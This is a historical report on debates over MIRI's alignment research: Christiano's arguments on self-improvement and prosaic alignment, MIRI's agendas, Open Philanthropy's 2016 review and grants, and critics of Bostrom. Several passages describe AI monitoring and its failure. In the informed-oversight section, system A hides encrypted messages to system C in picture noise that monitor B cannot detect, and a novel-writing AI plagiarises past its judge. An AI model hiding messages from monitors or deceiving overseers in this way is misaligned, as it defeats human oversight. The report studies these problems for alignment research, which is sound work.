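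Christiano answers the obvious objection that A might make billions of changes to itself, and a single mistake could be permanent. He argues that only tens of changes matter. Ten improvements of 30% each already multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the system is so much better at designing AI that whatever people had worked out beforehand is obsolete. The system can also make changes in large batches without losing much speed. If it waits until a 30% improvement is ready, it never runs at less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had.

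Christiano also thinks the dangerous kind of bug is rare, since it would have to subtly change what the program pursues while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. Older versions could monitor newer ones, and an unexpected situation would be unlikely to defeat several monitoring systems at once. This is reassuring about the step from A to B, but Christiano assumes that A already shares human values, so it doesn't help with the smiling-face machine, whose goal was wrong from the start.

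Yudkowsky commented on the version that Christiano posted to MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. He agreed that doing the work early would have no advantage if an AI already had the right preferences and could match all the mathematicians who might otherwise do it, while working faster. But he expected a large "competence gap". Christiano took this to mean that an AI would learn to design powerful successors long before it could make them do what it wanted. He did not think the second task was "super-hard", especially for people who had already built one AI that did what they wanted. He would be surprised if an AI understood why it was so capable but could not work out why it was motivated to do the right things, even with people there to explain it.

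Both men had now identified the point they disagreed on, but neither had much evidence about the size of the gap. Christiano's posts also appeared on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to develop. An archived copy of the self-improvement post on that site has no comments, but archives often lose them.

### Fallenstein's partial change of mind

Benya_Fallenstein (2014) gave the fullest reply in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* on 21 November, about a month before MIRI released the Agent Foundations agenda that Fallenstein wrote with Soares. (The first name also appears as Benja.) Christiano's post and later talks with Yudkowsky and Soares had made Fallenstein "update significantly" towards Christiano's view. Fallenstein had not considered the argument before and thanked Christiano for it.

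The reply restates the argument as a plan. People first build an agent as good as they are at mathematical philosophy, such as deciding which new axioms to trust. The agent improves itself ten or twenty times, and each version stays to watch the next one for errors and for thoughts like "let's deceive my predecessor". If a version finds a bug in its successor, somebody can shut the successor down and fix it. The final version then designs a decision-making method reliable enough for an intelligence explosion.

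Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of working, but only if the first agent had a clean design that its makers understood, a condition Christiano had not stated. Otherwise, nobody could be confident that the monitors were seeing everything. This condition matters for the later dispute over prosaic alignment, in which Christiano considered systems without such a design.

Two doubts remained about the first agent. Its makers might not be able to know whether it was pursuing the goals they gave it, and it might reason badly about problems they had never tested it on. Fallenstein worried more about its reasoning. A formal proof can give confidence about untested cases, but no comparable method exists for mathematical philosophy. Fallenstein suspected that natural selection had given people, like the animals that manage to live in cities, a robustness that engineers could not yet copy.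 People's ability to cope with strange new problems therefore might not mean that any generally intelligent system would cope with them.

According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried more about the agent's goals. He at first expected an AI to keep its goals, good or bad, intact through an intelligence explosion if it could prove fifty interesting theorems that top mathematicians, after a month of checking, found correct and insightful. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems would not test how the AI reasoned when it had to revise its basic picture of the world or stopped treating itself as separate from its surroundings. Yudkowsky then changed his position considerably. This account is second-hand, and Fallenstein hoped it did not misrepresent Yudkowsky.

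In the comments, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that knowing the agent's goals was the main difficulty, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help. He thought Fallenstein's examples were part of the problem of making good predictions about the world, and that the usual techniques could handle them.

Fallenstein then reported another of Yudkowsky's reasons, that AI would probably help improve itself well before it reached human level. Yudkowsky compared this to programmers using compilers instead of writing machine code, and to Eurisko, a program that had helped its author, Douglas Lenat, improve it. Christiano agreed that machines might automate most current tasks in AI research long before human-level AI, but he was sceptical about Eurisko.

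Fallenstein found Yudkowsky's scenario plausible but was "not convinced" that it justified the kind of work MIRI was doing, because people could probably give the system a small layer that only they could change. Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs, already does something similar. A user can replace its checker with a more powerful one by proving that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one would have accepted. Milawa avoids Löb's obstacle because the part that makes the replacement stays fixed. Fallenstein did not think this would suit an AI acting in the world, but wrote that MIRI should explore such tricks if low-level self-improvement was an important reason for its research.

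This exchange was better than most in the debate over the agendas. Fallenstein stated Christiano's argument fairly, added a missing premise, conceded much of the rest and said where the two still disagreed. Fallenstein also expected to spend more time on other ways of modelling self-improvement, while continuing to work with something like formal proofs.

The agenda changed less. Vingean reflection, its name for reasoning about more intelligent agents, remained one of its topics. In the version with the later title, Soares and Fallenstein say they chose research that people cannot safely delegate to machines, because it is risky to delegate a task before understanding exactly what it is. They also expect aligned systems to have "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those for misaligned ones. This answers the substance of Christiano's point about delegation without naming him. The agenda does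 not address Fallenstein's own doubt about whether current work on self-reference was the right preparation.

### Agents that act on predicted approval

Christiano also questioned whether a powerful AI needed a far-reaching goal of its own. He proposed "approval-directed agents", which choose the action they expect a person to approve of after thinking it over. If this worked, the designers would not have to write down everything people value and get it right the first time.

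An example that Taylor and colleagues use for a different purpose shows the attraction. A machine looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, or to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. It may prefer the laboratories if finding a cure is its only goal, but has a reason to reject them if it predicts what its users would approve of.

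MIRI engaged with this proposal in detail in its machine-learning agenda. Taylor and colleagues cite six of Christiano's posts, all published before MIRI announced the agenda on 4 May 2016.

| Date | Christiano's post | What MIRI took from it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2015 | "Mimicry and Meeting Halfway" | If an AI does what a trusted person would have done, the result should be no worse than if that person had its abilities |
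| 28 November 2015 | "Abstract approval-direction" | Human approval may be a relatively safe thing to optimise |
| 5 December 2015 | "Scalable AI control" | Safety methods have to keep working as systems become more intelligent |
| 3 January 2016 | "Active Learning for Opaque, Powerful Predictors" | A system might detect unclear cases by predicting the answers to all possible questions together |
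| 21 February 2016 | "Approval-directed algorithm learning" | More of the case for acting on approval |
| 1 April 2016 | "The Informed Oversight Problem" | An overseer can be cleverer than a system and still miss its bad actions |

Taylor and colleagues use the example of a machine that writes novels to examine the last problem. The machine may be much less intelligent than its human judge, but it can copy and reword an old novel. Doing this is easier than detecting it, so the judge may approve a plagiarized novel.

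In their other example, system A makes pictures of cats and system B has to check that A is not sending secret messages to system C. The smallest details of a digital picture look like random noise. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which makes the message look random too, and hide it in those details. Only C has the private key needed to read it. B can't tell a picture with a hidden message from one without, even if B is more intelligent than A.

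Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. If the system writes a novel, for example, the report might list the books it borrows from, even when that lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues take this suggestion seriously but ask what form the report should have when nobody knows in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages.

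They also raise doubts about imitation. A machine might need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to imitate one designing a jet engine, and building that model could be much harder than training the machine to do engineering. A badly specified machine might operate on the trusted person's brain to find out what that person would have done.

MIRI explained Christiano's proposal, looked for ways it could fail, and listed research that might help. But Christiano himself first raised the criticism about oversight, so this was closer to joint work than to a reply by an opponent.

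In their acknowledgements, Taylor and colleagues say that Christiano strongly influenced two of their eight topics, informed oversight and robust human imitation. By this report's standard, MIRI acted on his proposals, but it is less clear that it acted on his criticism of the self-improvement research. The new agenda does not include stable self-improvement among its topics, and it mentions self-modification mainly as something to prevent. But MIRI kept half of its research team on other work, and no document cites his 2014 argument as the reason for the new agenda.

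### The case for prosaic alignment

Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment" on 19 November 2016, nearly four months after the full machine-learning agenda and almost two years after Agent Foundations. None of the four agendas could have included a reply to it.

1. *Researchers may build advanced AI from known methods.* Christiano thought the chance was above 10% that they would do so without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If this was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.
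2. *They would not know how to align it.* They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which works when somebody can calculate a reward. Nobody could calculate whether a system was carrying out human wishes. An automated company that maximised profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort people and manipulate governments.
3. *Keeping such systems weak would be unreliable.* Everyone might agree to use only systems that people could control, but anyone who cheated would have an economic advantage, and a few cheats might quickly overtake the honest majority.
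4. *Work can begin now.* Researchers lack some details of the future system, but he thought these would save a limited amount of effort. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the design in advance makes the work at most four times as efficient.
5. *The work is valuable even if new ideas turn out to be necessary.* A future system would probably still use many of today's techniques. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and an early arrival made known methods more likely.

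Christiano concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. The third step remained central to his thinking. In 2021 he said on the AXRP podcast that if delegating work to AI is far more efficient than the alternatives, people may have no good way to opt out.

According to Christiano, MIRI thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. MIRI thought people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply, and would be in serious trouble if they built the AI before they did. Yudkowsky had made much the same point at the October 2013 meeting when he said that a project would have to build safety in from the start.

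Jessica Taylor, the first author of the machine-learning agenda, listed the reasons for this in early 2017, after many conversations with both sides. She checked with Soares that her list was close to his main reasons for the Agent Foundations approach. The argument starts from the fact that developers train a neural network by adjusting it repeatedly until it performs well, without needing to understand how it does so. For example, a network might learn to predict which mathematical claims are true, but its developers would still lack a theory of logical uncertainty because they wouldn't know how the network makes its predictions.

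Designers who understood the principles of intelligence could explain why their AI took a particular action and would have reason to expect it to act well in new situations. Developers who only searched for something that worked could not explain its actions. They might select a system because it succeeded on small tasks, then find that it pursued something else on large ones. More tests on small tasks would not supply the missing explanation. On this view, a safe system has to be designed to be understood, because people can't add the understanding afterwards.

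Christiano replied that claiming nobody can solve a problem means ruling out every possible solution, and that MIRI had no argument rigorous enough to support much confidence in such a claim. He added that if MIRI was right, a convincing demonstration would be extremely useful because it would show developers that they could not catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate to avoid disaster.

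This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that prosaic alignment will fail. To justify its research, MIRI needed only the weaker claim that theory was more likely to succeed. But it also had to hope that the theory would arrive before somebody built powerful AI without it, and there is no reason to expect theory sooner just because it would be safer.

Only Christiano's earlier posts can be used to judge whether the agenda authors considered his view in time. By July 2016, Taylor and colleagues had accepted the demand in "Scalable AI control" that safety methods keep pace with a system's abilities, and had written an agenda about systems similar to those of 2016. MIRI had therefore considered advanced AI built from known methods before Christiano made his full case for giving it priority. *Concrete Problems* also started from current machine learning, but Christiano helped write it, so it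 can't count as a reply to him.

### The criticism of 2018 and the debates of 2021–2022

By the end of 2016, MIRI's researchers had answered the self-improvement argument and examined approval-directed agents, but they had not published a detailed criticism of the larger scheme Christiano was building. He first set it out in early 2016 as ALBA and later developed it into "iterated distillation and amplification".

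The central idea, capability amplification, is that a person with several copies of an AI can answer harder questions than the AI can alone. Developers train a new AI to match the whole team, give the person copies of the new one, and repeat. If every round preserves the AI's good behaviour, the result should be a powerful system that still does what people want.

Yudkowsky wrote his objections to Christiano's scheme on 16 March 2018, and MIRI published them that year with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" for which the whole scheme worked. He thought Christiano's answer to one objection often made another difficulty worse.

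Part of the dispute was over how precisely a trained system has to do what its makers want. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano believed that more computing power, or some form of repetition, could close the gap between an AI that mostly does the right thing and one that does it very precisely. Yudkowsky expected strange faults that would take much longer to remove. He cited generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another can't detect, as evidence that such methods do not simply work the first time.

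This was a serious reply, but it came about two years after ALBA. Some of the ideas it addressed were newer than the agendas, so the delay does not show that MIRI ignored a finished proposal in 2016. The reply settled little. In 2019 Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and that nobody had made them precise.

In late 2021 MIRI organised and published a long series of written discussions among Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and others. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their time on how fast AI would improve, a question Yudkowsky had earlier debated with Robin Hanson. Christiano complained that people at MIRI kept treating rapid self-improvement as a background assumption when they explained why prosaic alignment would not help. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had also disagreed about that assumption in 2013.

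In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One was that people must succeed on the first really dangerous attempt. Christiano replied the same month with his own list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that there would be such an attempt, but he thought researchers could learn something useful from experiments and failures before it.

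## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky, reviewed MIRI's research with the help of four technical advisors: Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei, who had been arguing with MIRI for years, and Chris Olah of Google Brain. As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four had just written *Concrete Problems* with two colleagues. They therefore had a rival agenda. Open Philanthropy also consulted outside academics, so its conclusions did not depend on these four alone.

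### How the review worked

MIRI gave Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Two were published or posted papers on logical uncertainty, one was an unfinished draft on the same subject, and one was a conference paper on reflection. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, which it called logical induction, so it presented that result in person. All five belonged to the part of the Agent Foundations agenda that MIRI calls "highly reliable agent design".

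Two of the four advisors reviewed each written result. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It counts seven outside reviews from these eight people: two for each of the three papers on logical uncertainty, and one for the paper on reflection, because few people had the background to assess it. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the Research Priorities document, was by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. At the end, he, Karnofsky, their colleague Nick Beckstead and the advisors discussed the research for a full day.

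Few small research groups get this much attention from a funder, but the review had serious gaps. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, although MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work. There was no outside reviewer, partly because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. The sample also favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether an additional researcher would be worth paying for. It avoided older work partly because Christiano might have collaborated on it. Both choices make sense for a decision about future hiring, but they make the review a poor guide to MIRI's whole record.

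### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the Agent Foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Some of its advisors thought that solving MIRI's problems could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

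According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the advisors' discussion, an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce the reviewed work in one to three years, and a supervised student would be substantially faster. The estimate covers five selected results, not everything MIRI did with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015, so comparing the two would understate MIRI's output. Soares later counted ten papers directly related to MIRI's agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

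The paper on reflection was an exception. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software for a program that has to check each new version of itself before installing it. Löb's theorem stops such a program from trusting a successor that reasons in the same way, but their software lets it trust its successors for a fixed number of updates. A version that assumes that four extremely large sets exist can trust proofs that assume only three, the next version can trust proofs that assume two, and so on. Each successor still has to use a weaker system, but the user can choose how many successors there will be.

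In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls this work an important milestone and estimates that about 20 people could have started it immediately. The reviewer also warns that nobody had yet used it on a real self-updating program. One advisor thought the work about as promising as other AI safety research, while another thought it less promising than usual.

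The two finished papers on logical uncertainty did worse. One reviewer explains logical uncertainty with the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, which nobody knows. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. Someone who can't do the calculation should give it a probability of about 1/10. "Inductive Coherence" presents a method that respects logical relations, such as the requirement that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" presents a method that learns from statistical patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared so far.

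The two outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" found no error in the mathematics but were not impressed. One objected that the method's running time is doubly exponential. A calculation that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, needs about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. The same reviewer had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their writers had "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area.

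"Asymptotic Convergence" is about a forecaster that learns the results of its predictions late. One outside reviewer illustrated the problem with a case where the result of prediction n arrives after eⁿ further steps. By step 1,000, the forecaster has seen only six results and can't tell which source of advice to trust. The paper therefore makes strong assumptions, including that one of the available predictors is already the best possible. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two.

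### Three criticisms and Soares's replies

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) quotes passages from the reviews and answers them in 24 numbered comments. He often agrees with the reviewers.

One advisor objected that inductive coherence describes only what a system will eventually do, given enough time. The system may still be certain now of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake later. The advisor wanted research on whether a particular system behaves reasonably now, and gave an example from Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate how much reward each option will bring. If the system has ten options that are all worth nothing, and its estimates are slightly wrong in random directions, the highest estimate will probably be above zero, so the system will overestimate the option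 it picks. Double Q-learning reduces this error by using a second set of estimates to value the option that the first set selects.

Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but thought that machine-learning researchers would do it anyway and that MIRI would contribute more on problems they ignored. He also defended slow algorithms. The existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", which he considered progress. This is a fair account of why MIRI chose the subject, but it doesn't show that a guarantee about unlimited time is much help in understanding a system that has to act now.

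Another advisor expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, using logic when it helped, and doubted that a problem about theorem-provers would affect them. Soares replied that rules of thumb also have to approximate something. He argued that if the ideal they approximate can't reason about itself without contradiction, the approximation probably won't work well either. The reply is reasonable, but Soares weakened it in another comment, where he agreed with a different reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into the same difficulty, and observed that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to formalize that observation and thought logical induction had begun to do so.

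The third criticism was that the main proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had gaps. The first outside reviewer said that they left the results unestablished, but suspected that someone could repair them with considerable effort. The reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives each source of advice a weight and reduces that weight exponentially as the source makes errors. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor published clarifications, and MIRI added them to the online version of the paper. But Soares rejected the standard method because the paper already describes a series of fair coins on which it fails. Each time a coin comes up heads, the method ends up almost certain of heads.

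This was his most complete answer, since anyone can check the counterexample. The other outside reviewer was not convinced by the same section's argument for abandoning the usual measures of performance. Soares said he agreed with "pretty much all" of that review, but he did not respond to this point.

Soares also identified what he thought were the two underlying disagreements. He did not expect people to understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems by default, and he thought Open Philanthropy's advisors didn't either, but he was more pessimistic than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first, perhaps causing a shift as large as the earlier one from expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) to deep learning. If he was wrong about the second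 point, MIRI might produce a good theory of reasoning that nobody building advanced AI could use. He promised to write more about both points.

### How well MIRI predicted the reviews

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares estimated the chances that an outside reviewer would call each result bad, "meh" or good. He warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Result | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
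|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, strongly favourable |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both negative |
| Draft on "optimal predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, according to Open Philanthropy, which did not publish the reviews |

Suppose the five published reviews count as one good, two "meh" and two bad. Multiplying the chances Soares gave to each outcome produces

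0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.0044.

Someone who gave every outcome one chance in three would score (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0041. By this rough measure, Soares did hardly better than chance, mostly because he underrated the reflection paper. His written predictions were better. He correctly expected reviewers to doubt that the mathematics was hard, to ask what it was for, and to complain that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored obvious simplifications. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought that paper's result was incorrect, and the first outside reviewer came close to saying so.

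MIRI also made a broader prediction, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, poor reviews were weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a funder thinks progress and no progress equally likely, and expects disappointing reviews 80% of the time if there was progress and 95% of the time if there was none. Disappointing reviews should then lower the funder's estimate of the chance of progress only from 50% to 46%. But an unproductive group could use this defence equally well. The defence also does not fit the reflection paper, since an outside reviewer recognised the quality of that work without any long conversation.

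Soares later said that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other. He had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, but Open Philanthropy thought he meant only the outside reviews. He did not consider "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" compelling by itself. They mattered to MIRI because the obvious way to achieve one paper's goal ruled out the other's, and trying to achieve both had led to logical induction. The reviewers mostly judged each paper separately, so they could easily miss this, although one advisor noticed the conflict and thought it might be the more interesting result. MIRI had also offered a game theory paper that Soares thought outside reviewers would like better, but Open Philanthropy did not select it because it did not meet the other criteria.

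### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, and published its reasons in September 2016. It thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own judgment. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about its work. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a greater variety of approaches in the field, and it thought MIRI should receive something for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail. Part of the money was compensation for the time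 MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy also criticized MIRI on points unrelated to its theorems. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It also worried that MIRI had limited contact with universities and lacked practical experience in machine learning. The only exception it named was Taylor, a recent hire.

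In its response to the grant, MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. MIRI thought logical induction justified more confidence in the earlier papers than the reviewers had, but conceded that its own explanations might be weak.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within effective altruism, found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If MIRI couldn't persuade Dewey in 100 hours, he asked, how would it persuade anyone in the wider AI community? Soares took much of the blame. Dewey had asked him which particular failure an AI would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to name one. He later thought he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose its topics by identifying such failures. When Dewey wrote down his understanding halfway through the process,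 Soares found that it was wrong on many points.

### Where the machine-learning agenda came from

MIRI's second agenda was probably not a response to these criticisms, although it addresses the kind of AI that the advisors thought Agent Foundations would not help with. MIRI announced it on 4 May 2016, four months before Open Philanthropy published its decision, and the review had probably not got far by then. One outside reviewer cites a paper from May 2016, so that reviewer cannot have finished before that month.

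Later in 2016, one of Soares's colleagues said the reason for the new agenda was that MIRI wanted some research that would be useful even if human-level AI came soon and the first such systems were no better understood than the deep learning of the day. This concern is very close to the advisors' point about deep learning within 20 years, and MIRI thanked all four advisors for ideas or discussion in its announcement. MIRI may well have developed the concern partly in conversation with them. But no document links the agenda to their criticism of Agent Foundations, and Soares said that MIRI had not talked much with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt about the reasoning behind its research.

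Open Philanthropy didn't treat the new agenda as a solution either. It hadn't reviewed the agenda thoroughly, because MIRI had done very little work on it yet. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate the results more highly than those of Agent Foundations, but that MIRI might have less to add on problems closer to ordinary machine learning.

MIRI seems to have kept its main direction after the review and the grant. In its fundraising appeal that autumn, Soares still wanted to make the first generally intelligent systems easier to understand than the machine learning of 2016. His example of what MIRI hoped to achieve was still a goal he had set the year before, a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and a naturalized version would have to understand that it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI had answered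 much of the criticism and corrected a proof, but by this report's standard it had not acted on the criticism of the agenda itself.

### Dewey's assessment in 2017

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but none of the drafts presented MIRI's views well, so he used a simpler argument. The argument is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones may be catastrophic, so they should begin by working out such an account.

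Dewey agreed that some mistakes could be catastrophic and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he thought AIXI was a good example of one that had not. He thought there was about a 20% chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and other people did little alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to make MIRI's unnecessary, especially research on training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Much of his hope for that research came from Christiano's writing.

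Dewey also counted it against MIRI that so few AI researchers supported this part of its work. He argued that they were not simply hostile to MIRI, since Russell and others had taken up value alignment and corrigibility. He acknowledged that a small following could be misleading, because he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers advocated it. But for decision theory he could rely on a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously, and he had no comparable support for the rest.

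Soares thought this a decent summary but wanted to change the claim about minor mistakes. He was thinking of early decisions that look harmless but are very hard to undo, and did not expect every small bug to cause a catastrophe. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares thought that if a careful team failed to build safe AI, the system would most likely either not work at all or be misaligned in a way the team could easily see but not fix.

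He also disputed the comparison with AIXI, because AIXI mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Bayes, Turing and Shannon. These are much better examples of useful theory, but people remember them because they succeeded, so they show that basic theory can help engineers but are little evidence of how often a new attempt will. Dewey's evidence had a weakness too, since he acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough to apply complete theories to real systems.

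Dewey still thought Open Philanthropy should support some of this research. He expected other funders to neglect it and considered a 10% chance of its being very useful worth some money. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and he was undecided about paying for it to do more.

### The larger grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable to MIRI's research. Lewis conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

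The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. This was close to the kind of support that Dewey had noted was missing, and logical induction now had the expert review it lacked in 2016. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field and was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement.

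A single review is little evidence for such a change. A funder that asks enough people may eventually find one distinguished admirer of even weak research, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many it had asked. But one good judge's opinion can support a claim as modest as Open Philanthropy's. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, and it had become more confident only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

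Open Philanthropy changed its position more than MIRI did. In 2016 it expected that renewing its grant after two years would require a clearer case for the relevance of MIRI's research, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some new benefit. The result that changed its mind came from the Agent Foundations programme and already existed when Open Philanthropy wrote those conditions.

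### MIRI's later changes of direction

MIRI eventually moved its main effort away from Agent Foundations. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new research directions that involved much more engineering, according to a January 2024 strategy statement by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, though it continued some research.

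Bourgon admits that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what safety would probably require. This resembles Open Philanthropy's verdict on MIRI, but he does not mention the 2016 review, and he gives other reasons for the change. Some of MIRI's staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public and politicians had also been more willing to listen to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected.

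## Bostrom, the Puerto Rico meeting and AI researchers who doubted the danger

MIRI argued with Steinhardt, Christiano and Open Philanthropy mostly in meetings, forum comments and commissioned reviews. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* started a much more public debate. Bostrom argues that AI will very probably match human intelligence eventually, and may become vastly more intelligent within a few years or even hours after that. It could then be dangerous without any malice. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might turn the whole galaxy into paperclips. If its goal is to make exactly one million, it might use up everything else checking that it had counted correctly.

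Four sceptics published objections between 2014 and 2016: the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher John Searle and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Bostrom himself does not appear to have published a reply to any of them, but MIRI's staff, Stuart Russell and others defended him.

### Ernest Davis on power and ethics

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) calls the first three chapters of Bostrom's book the best survey he has seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but finds serious flaws in the rest. He later published this review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

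Davis doubts that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and writes equations for its growth. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks the case for a fast rise in intelligence depends on it. Bostrom also expects a human-level machine to become superintelligent if people make it bigger and faster. Davis replies that speed only saves time, since a machine running a tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times as long. As for size, he argues that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without bringing great power, so a superintelligence might compare with people only as an elephant compares with a mouse.

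Davis also thinks that teaching a machine what people today consider ethical is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator, and Davis argues that it could hardly manipulate people without understanding their morals. He doesn't see why its designers couldn't then get it to follow those morals. He suggests choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't influence their preferences, and telling it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He means this only as a minimum standard, to stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving people. He would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out ethics for itself. He also thinks every robot should have an off switch that it can't reach, perhaps attached to a small grenade.

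Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which MIRI posted on 6 February 2015. He considered the review one of the more substantive criticisms of MIRI's assumptions, but thought it exaggerated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom does not say that intelligence can be infinite, and he presents his equations only as illustrations.

On speed, Bensinger answered that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. Machine scientists that thought a million times as fast as people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. This is a good reply about thinking, but science also needs experiments. Suppose a discovery takes nine years of thought and one year of experiments that can't be sped up. Thinking a million times as fast cuts the nine years to about five minutes, but the discovery still takes a year, which is only ten times as fast as before. Bensinger concedes something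 similar in a footnote, where the scientists have to wait for a particle accelerator.

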